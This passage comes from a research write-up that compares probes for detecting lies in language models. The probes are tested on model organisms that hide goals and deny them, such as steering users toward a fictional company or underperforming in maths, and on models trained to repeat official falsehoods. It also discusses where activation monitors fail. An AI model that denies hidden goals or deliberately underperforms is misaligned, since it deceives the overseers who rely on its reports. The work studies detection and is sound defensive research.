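Neither the city nor the final word alone predicts the label, so the probe has to combine them. This design guards against shortcuts better than the Apollo probe's prompts, where only one side contains the instruction to deceive.

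The largest of the four probes, the axial probe, is a small transformer that attends first across tokens and then across layers. It reads six layers of the model at every token of the last user message and reply, while a standard linear probe reads one layer at one token.

At test time, the researchers often append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", score the transcript once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and subtract the second score from the first. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.3 with "Yes" and 0.7 with "No", and a conversation about fraud raises both scores by 0.2. The "Yes" score alone would look more suspicious, but the difference stays at −0.4.

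### One denial from two models

One test compares two model organisms that deny having the same hidden goal, but only one of them has the goal and is lying. The researchers removed the reasoning, which left structurally identical transcripts, so a monitor that read only the text would have no basis for telling them apart. The axial probe separated the two sets of activations with an AUROC of 99.5%.

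The activations come from two different fine-tuned models, though, which might differ for reasons unrelated to lying. In a control experiment, Zolfaghari found that a probe can tell fine-tuned versions apart even when they were trained on random data. The axial probe was trained on FIBS rather than on this pair of models, so it is less likely to rely on such differences, but a consistent difference between the two models could still separate their scores by chance.

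An organism called "bird-labs" allows a tighter comparison. When the system prompt labels the user an enterprise customer, the model steers questions about graphics processors towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. When the prompt labels the user a free customer, it behaves like the original model. The weights and the question are the same, and only one line of the prompt differs.

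For enterprise users, the probe flagged 94% of the model's denials of the Bird Labs goal, while wrongly flagging 2% of its honest denials of other goals. For free users, it flagged only 2% of the Bird Labs denials at the same cut-off. The probe therefore cannot be responding only to the model's weights, to the word "enterprise" or to the mention of Bird Labs. The AUROC for free users was 75%, so the scores still carried some information about the goal.

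Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model in its free-tier role may in some sense believe that it has no hidden goal. If a harmful goal is active only in one role, a model questioned in another role could sincerely deny having it, and the probe could find no sign of lying. Ghosh's scholar of 1500 raised a similar difficulty, since the readings also followed the role.

### Results on the other organisms

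The probe did less well on the rest of the model organisms. To get these figures, Hollinsworth and colleagues compared each model's denials of its own goal with its honest denials of the other models' goals, again without the reasoning. The baseline asks the model whether it responded truthfully and compares the log-probabilities of "No" and "Yes", without using a probe.

| Organism | Axial probe, AUROC | Lies caught at 2% false positives | Baseline, AUROC |
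|---|---|---|---|
| Bird-labs | 1.00 | 94% | 0.99 |
| Animal welfare | 0.94 | 50% | 0.92 |
| Optimism towards Anthropic staff | 0.91 | 42% | 0.85 |
| Invented citations | 0.91 | 37% | 0.86 |
| Self-promotion | 0.90 | 17% | 0.91 |
| User is male | 0.83 | 25% | 0.96 |
| User is female | 0.81 | 48% | 0.97 |
| Underperforming in maths | 0.63 | 5% | 0.72 |

The baseline's median is 0.91, the same as the probe's, so the information the probe reads also affects the model's answer to a direct question, at least in its log-probabilities. For the two gender organisms, the question alone works much better than the probe. The probe still succeeds, but these results weaken the case that a large probe is needed to extract the information.

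Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe's weak signal on the maths organism may be accurate, because the model may not represent itself as underperforming when asked about it without prior context. A second detector, which has a language model answer questions about the activations, also did worst on this organism. When the researchers put an example of the behaviour earlier in the conversation, such as a maths question with the model's wrong answer, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

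That explanation is plausible, but it brings the circularity back. The researchers kept only lies whose reasoning showed the hidden goal, then explained a failure to detect them by doubting that the model held the belief. One way to reconcile the two is that they removed the reasoning before measuring the activations, so the model had to recover the goal from its weights. The test with an earlier example does not settle the matter either, because it puts evidence of the behaviour into the transcript, which makes the denial more like the falsehoods in FIBS.

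### Lies that nobody built in

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested models that had learned to make false statements during their developers' ordinary training. Models from Chinese companies often repeat official positions on politically sensitive subjects. The researchers put 90 such questions to six models and had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate the answers. On every model except the smallest, all four probes separated the false answers from the truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98.

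This is the most natural example of trained lying in any of these studies, but the comparison is easy. It leaves out between 81% and 92% of the answers, which Haiku rated as neither clearly deceptive nor fully truthful. The truthful answers came from between 2 and 22 of the questions, depending on the model, so a probe could score better partly by recognising the topic. Haiku rated the answers against the facts, and the test did not separately check what the model believed about each question.

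Another test first checked what the model believed. The researchers kept exam questions that a model answered identically ten times out of ten, then added an answer key that led it to switch. They then asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the key. On Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, both the axial probe and the model's own log-probabilities were close to perfect at detecting lies. With a cut-off chosen on FIBS, the axial probe flagged 53% to 97% of the lies on those models and on the larger models from two other families, with false positive rates of 0% to 7%. A fixed cut-off can therefore work on a different task, though the share of lies it catches varies widely between models.

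### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how the probes are scored. Cooney and colleagues emphasise balanced accuracy, and their best probe scored 0.65. Hollinsworth and colleagues emphasise AUROC. Their axial probe caught a median of 40% of the lies at a false positive rate of 2%, which gives a balanced accuracy of about (0.40 + 0.98) / 2, or 0.69. The tests are not identical, but the gap is small at this strict cut-off.

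The axial probe still scores higher when both studies use AUROC. In the closest comparison, Hollinsworth and colleagues report a median of 0.94 for the axial probe on the seven shared organisms, against 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. The axial probe had the model's reasoning in its context here, and the secret often appears explicitly in that reasoning. Qwen's chat template normally deletes earlier reasoning when a follow-up question is added, so the Did-You-Lie probe may have lacked it. The next table adds the axial probe's results without the reasoning, averaged across organisms. The Did-You-Lie figures are approximate because Hollinsworth and colleagues read them from a chart.

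| Organisms | Did-You-Lie probe | Axial probe with reasoning | Axial probe without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, optimism, self-promotion, animal welfare | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| User's gender | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Maths | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

Without the reasoning, the axial probe loses its advantage on the gender organisms and does worse than the older probe on maths. It keeps a clear lead on the other four. The results in the last column also involve a follow-up question, so the change from the middle column is not due to the reasoning alone.

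The size of the probe explains some of the lead. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained single-layer linear probes on the same FIBS data and got medians of 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer. The axial probe beats the best of these by 0.09, about half of the 0.19 gap, and beats the worst by at least the full 0.19. They chose the best layer using the test results, so a layer chosen in advance might score lower.

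Other causes account for at most about 0.11, and the researchers did not separate them. The training data are the obvious candidate, since the Did-You-Lie probe was trained on questions about which country a famous city is in. The models also differed, because Cooney and colleagues averaged over organisms built from Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6, while Hollinsworth and colleagues used only those from Qwen 3.6, where the gender models had learned their secret more thoroughly. The honest answers used for comparison also came from different questions. The source of the questions about the organisms' own goals mattered little, with medians of 0.93 and 0.95 for the two sources. Training the axial probe on the Did-You-Lie data, and the Did-You-Lie probe on FIBS, would show how much the data contribute.

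FIBS also has weaknesses as training data. It is largely artificial, only 5.5% of its transcripts contain reasoning, and other models wrote nearly all of the text that the probed models read. Hollinsworth and colleagues still found that the probes worked as monitors of AI agents, detecting hidden sabotage about as well as or better than language models that read the agents' actions. In November 2026, FAR.AI followed up with *SynthDeception*, a synthetic dataset of realistic agent scenarios in several domains. FAR.AI used it to test FIBS probes on models of increasing size and to train new probes. These tests show how well probes transfer to less artificial tasks, but determining whether a model with a trained secret is lying still depends on evidence of what it believes.
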